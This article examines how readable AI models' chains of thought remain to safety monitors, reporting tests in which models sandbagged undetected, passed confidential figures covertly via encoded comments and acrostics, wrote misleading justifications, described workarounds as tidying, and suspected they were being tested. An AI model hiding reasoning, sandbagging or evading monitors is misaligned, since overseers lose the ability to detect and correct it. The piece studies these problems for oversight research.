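OpenAI ran these tests with three kinds of monitor, all based on GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitor that saw only the chain of thought generally did worse on Astra than on Sol, and the one that saw the full record of reasoning and actions also did worse. The monitor that saw only the actions did better on Astra, but monitors that could read the reasoning still did substantially better overall than those that couldn't.

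Most of the decline came from Astra writing less. Its reasoning was shorter and more often empty, and it frequently lacked the evidence the monitor needed. When OpenAI compared chains of thought of similar length, the gap was much smaller among the longer ones. It remained on two sets of tasks, one about destructive actions and one in which a patient offers an opinion about a health question. There, a change to the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning showed no sign of the influence and gave a justification that looked independent. On coding tasks with no honest solution, Astra tended to describe its workaround as ordinary tidying of the code, while Sol was more open about bypassing the restriction.

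The better scores from actions alone reflect a real improvement in some tests, where Astra's final answers acknowledged the hint more often. But in another test, both models secretly passed on confidential figures, and Astra was easier to catch because it was worse at hiding them. Astra usually put the figures in conspicuous encoded comments, while Sol used subtler methods such as acrostics. OpenAI did not find that Astra intended to hide the figures any less than Sol did.

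OpenAI also tests how well a model can control its chain of thought when a user asks it to, for example by avoiding certain words. A model that can do this might be able to keep incriminating thoughts out of the text.

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Length of maths problem solved half the time without written reasoning (AISI) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Instructions about its reasoning that the model followed, in chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens (OpenAI) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
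| Instructions about its reasoning that the model followed (AISI) | 48% | 93% |
| Deliberately wrong answers that a monitor of the reasoning caught, after the model was told to evade it (OpenAI) | Nearly 100% | Under 11% |

In one test, the user asked a history question and told the model to think about anything but the question. Sol still named a likely answer in its reasoning. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a mug near the window, then answered correctly, so for a question this easy, its chain of thought did not record the computation behind the answer.

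The last row of the table comes from a test of sandbagging, in which OpenAI told the models to do badly on multiple-choice questions about dangerous subjects. Both models' accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. In a similar test with programming tasks, the monitor that read only the reasoning caught none of Astra's sandbagging when Astra had instructions to evade it. The first stage of OpenAI's regular monitoring system, which also had access to the model's actions, caught 2.1%. Actions help little here because a deliberate mistake can look exactly like an honest one. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that tried to hide its sandbagging.

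Other misconduct is much easier to detect from actions. OpenAI planted a server as a trap and told Astra to attack it. When the prompt didn't mention monitoring, a monitor that read only Astra's reasoning caught every successful attack. When the prompt said that such a monitor was present, but didn't ask Astra to evade it, Astra wrote much less reasoning and the monitor missed some attacks. In some runs at the highest reasoning setting, Astra wrote no reasoning and only issued commands. A monitor with the full record still caught every attack.

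### Can a model hide a long calculation?

Long calculations should be harder for a model to conceal if they have to pass through text. OpenAI tested this by asking Astra to solve a maths problem secretly while it worked on a programming task, and to hide the numerical answer in its code. The problems normally took Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens. Astra could solve some of them, but a monitor that had the full record and was told to look for irrelevant maths always noticed. OpenAI takes this as evidence that Astra can't yet conceal necessary reasoning inside text about something else.

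This fits the argument from the number of layers, but it doesn't prove that Astra lacks the ability. OpenAI asked for concealment in a prompt but didn't train the model for it. A model might also deliberately do worse on such a test. In a separate experiment, Astra made its reasoning less revealing when a prompt asked it to be less monitorable. OpenAI considers this a possible way for a misaligned model to distort these evaluations.

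A newer model may also need no written reasoning for misconduct that took an earlier model several pages. OpenAI found that Astra's control over its reasoning increased during reinforcement learning, and that this increase correlated with its ability to work without written reasoning. OpenAI is fairly confident that its grading put no significant direct pressure on the chain of thought, so avoiding such pressure may not be enough to keep the written reasoning informative.

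The trade publication Forkast reports that Astra uses recurrent depth, meaning that it runs some of its layers repeatedly before it writes a token. This would let longer calculations stay in the activations. But OpenAI is quite confident that architectural changes don't explain the difference in how well its models control their reasoning.

Unclear wording is a smaller problem so far. AISI found that Astra's reasoning was more compressed than that of earlier models and contained more unclear phrases, but was still generally understandable. Overseers outside the company often have to use summaries of the reasoning, and up to 80% of these were missing in AISI's long simulated cyberattacks.

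These findings come mostly from tests in which OpenAI told the model to misbehave or to hide. Without such instructions, OpenAI found Astra better behaved than Sol. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, its monitor raised 34 serious alarms about Astra and 73 about Sol. But the monitor had become less able to detect misconduct by Astra, so missed cases could account for a small part of the improvement. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release, acknowledges that developers need ways to audit alignment beyond reading the chain of thought.

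### Claude Mythos

Anthropic raised a similar concern in April 2026 about Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model in its most capable line. According to the personal blog monkfrom.earth, which quotes Anthropic's safety report, the company warned that better reasoning within a single pass makes it more plausible that a model could plan against its developers without any sign in the text. In one test, when a model continued to compromise a piece of research, its visible reasoning didn't match its actions in 65% of cases for Mythos Preview, compared with 5% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 8% for Sonnet 4.6.

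Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November. According to thezvi's summary of the safety report in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the model has stronger covert capabilities than its predecessors, but Anthropic doesn't consider them strong enough to overturn its argument that the risk from misalignment is low. thezvi accepts this for now, but worries that because each report assesses only what has changed since the last model, the argument could stay in use through a series of small changes after it has stopped being credible.

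Written suspicions of being tested cause another difficulty. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 and its more restricted version, Fable 5.2, voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. A suspicion in the text is more useful to an overseer than one that stays in the activations, because the overseer can then discount the test. But if the rate fell, the overseer couldn't tell from the text whether the model had stopped suspecting tests or just stopped writing about them.

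### Networks built for inspection

Developers could also make the layers themselves easier to follow. In an ordinary network, each unit may combine thousands of inputs, and each input may contribute to thousands of units. In a weight-sparse network, most weights are exactly zero. If only five of a unit's 5,000 input weights are non-zero, a person can examine all five.

Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers, the usual architecture for language models, in this way in 2025. To find the part of a model responsible for a task, they removed everything the task didn't need. One task was to close quoted text in a Python program with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The remaining circuit had one unit that detected quotation marks and another that distinguished single from double. A later layer then copied the type of the opening mark. On average, the circuits in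 these models were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

Gao and colleagues estimated that their sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. Setting more weights to zero made the circuits easier to read but the model less capable. Larger models improved this trade-off, but the researchers had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Llama 3.3 70B has more than a thousand times as many. A circuit for matching quotation marks is also much simpler than one for deciding whether to copy a novel would be.

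Another approach assigns named concepts to some of the network's middle units and makes the output depend on them. A story-writing model might have one unit for "humorous" and another for "follows an existing plot". If the second unit has a value of 0.9, the overseer has a reason to check for copying. The start-up Guide Labs released a language model of this kind with 8 billion weights, Steerling-8B, in February 2026. The company says it performs in the range of models trained on two to seven times as much data. If the company's comparison is right, the method loses little or no capability at that scale, though 8 billion weights is small next to the leading models.

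Naming a model's units doesn't guarantee that its computation is readable. Steerling-8B also uses concepts it found itself, along with a remainder that belongs to no concept, and either could contain information the overseer needs. Even a correctly named unit can carry extra information. Later layers could learn to treat 0.90 and 0.91 differently, although the overseer would read both values as meaning that the story follows an existing plot. Training on the overseer's verdicts would reward the learner for moving incriminating information to any place where the overseer can't read it.

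### The cost of staying readable

The case against readable computation is that people can do many things they can't explain, and a system that must explain every step gives up such abilities. A controller for a fusion reactor, for example, may work best by responding to patterns that have no name. AI systems assembled from understandable parts have repeatedly performed worse than large networks trained end to end. Rewarding correct answers also favours more compressed reasoning, because ordinary language is an inefficient way to express a vague correlation among hundreds of facts. Penalising text that departs from normal English may keep it looking like English without keeping the reasoning readable.

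Chain of thought is the best evidence that a readable method can also be the more capable one. Developers adopted it because models solved more problems when they wrote out the steps, and it kept that advantage for several years. Readable methods may also be enough for much of the most valuable work. Mathematics and programming already produce proofs and code that others can check, and a developer could use a narrow system for tasks such as reactor control. A developer could also divide a task among many calls to a model, each with a small part of the context, so that the calls can coordinate only through text the overseer can read. This takes more computation and may miss insights that depend on seeing the whole task at once.

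The results for Astra suggest that developers can still make a model's reasoning somewhat more readable. Monitoring generally improved as the models wrote more, so a developer could require longer reasoning or use a weaker model that depends on it. But these choices make the system more expensive or less capable, and competitors don't have to make them. Even with longer reasoning, monitoring still fell short on tasks where the prompt had influenced Astra's answer but Astra justified it as if it had reached it independently.

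OpenAI says it won't let monitorability decline further beyond some limit unless it has new ways to demonstrate that its models' alignment carries over to new situations. It hasn't given a figure for that limit. The alternatives it is considering include confessions and monitors that read activations.
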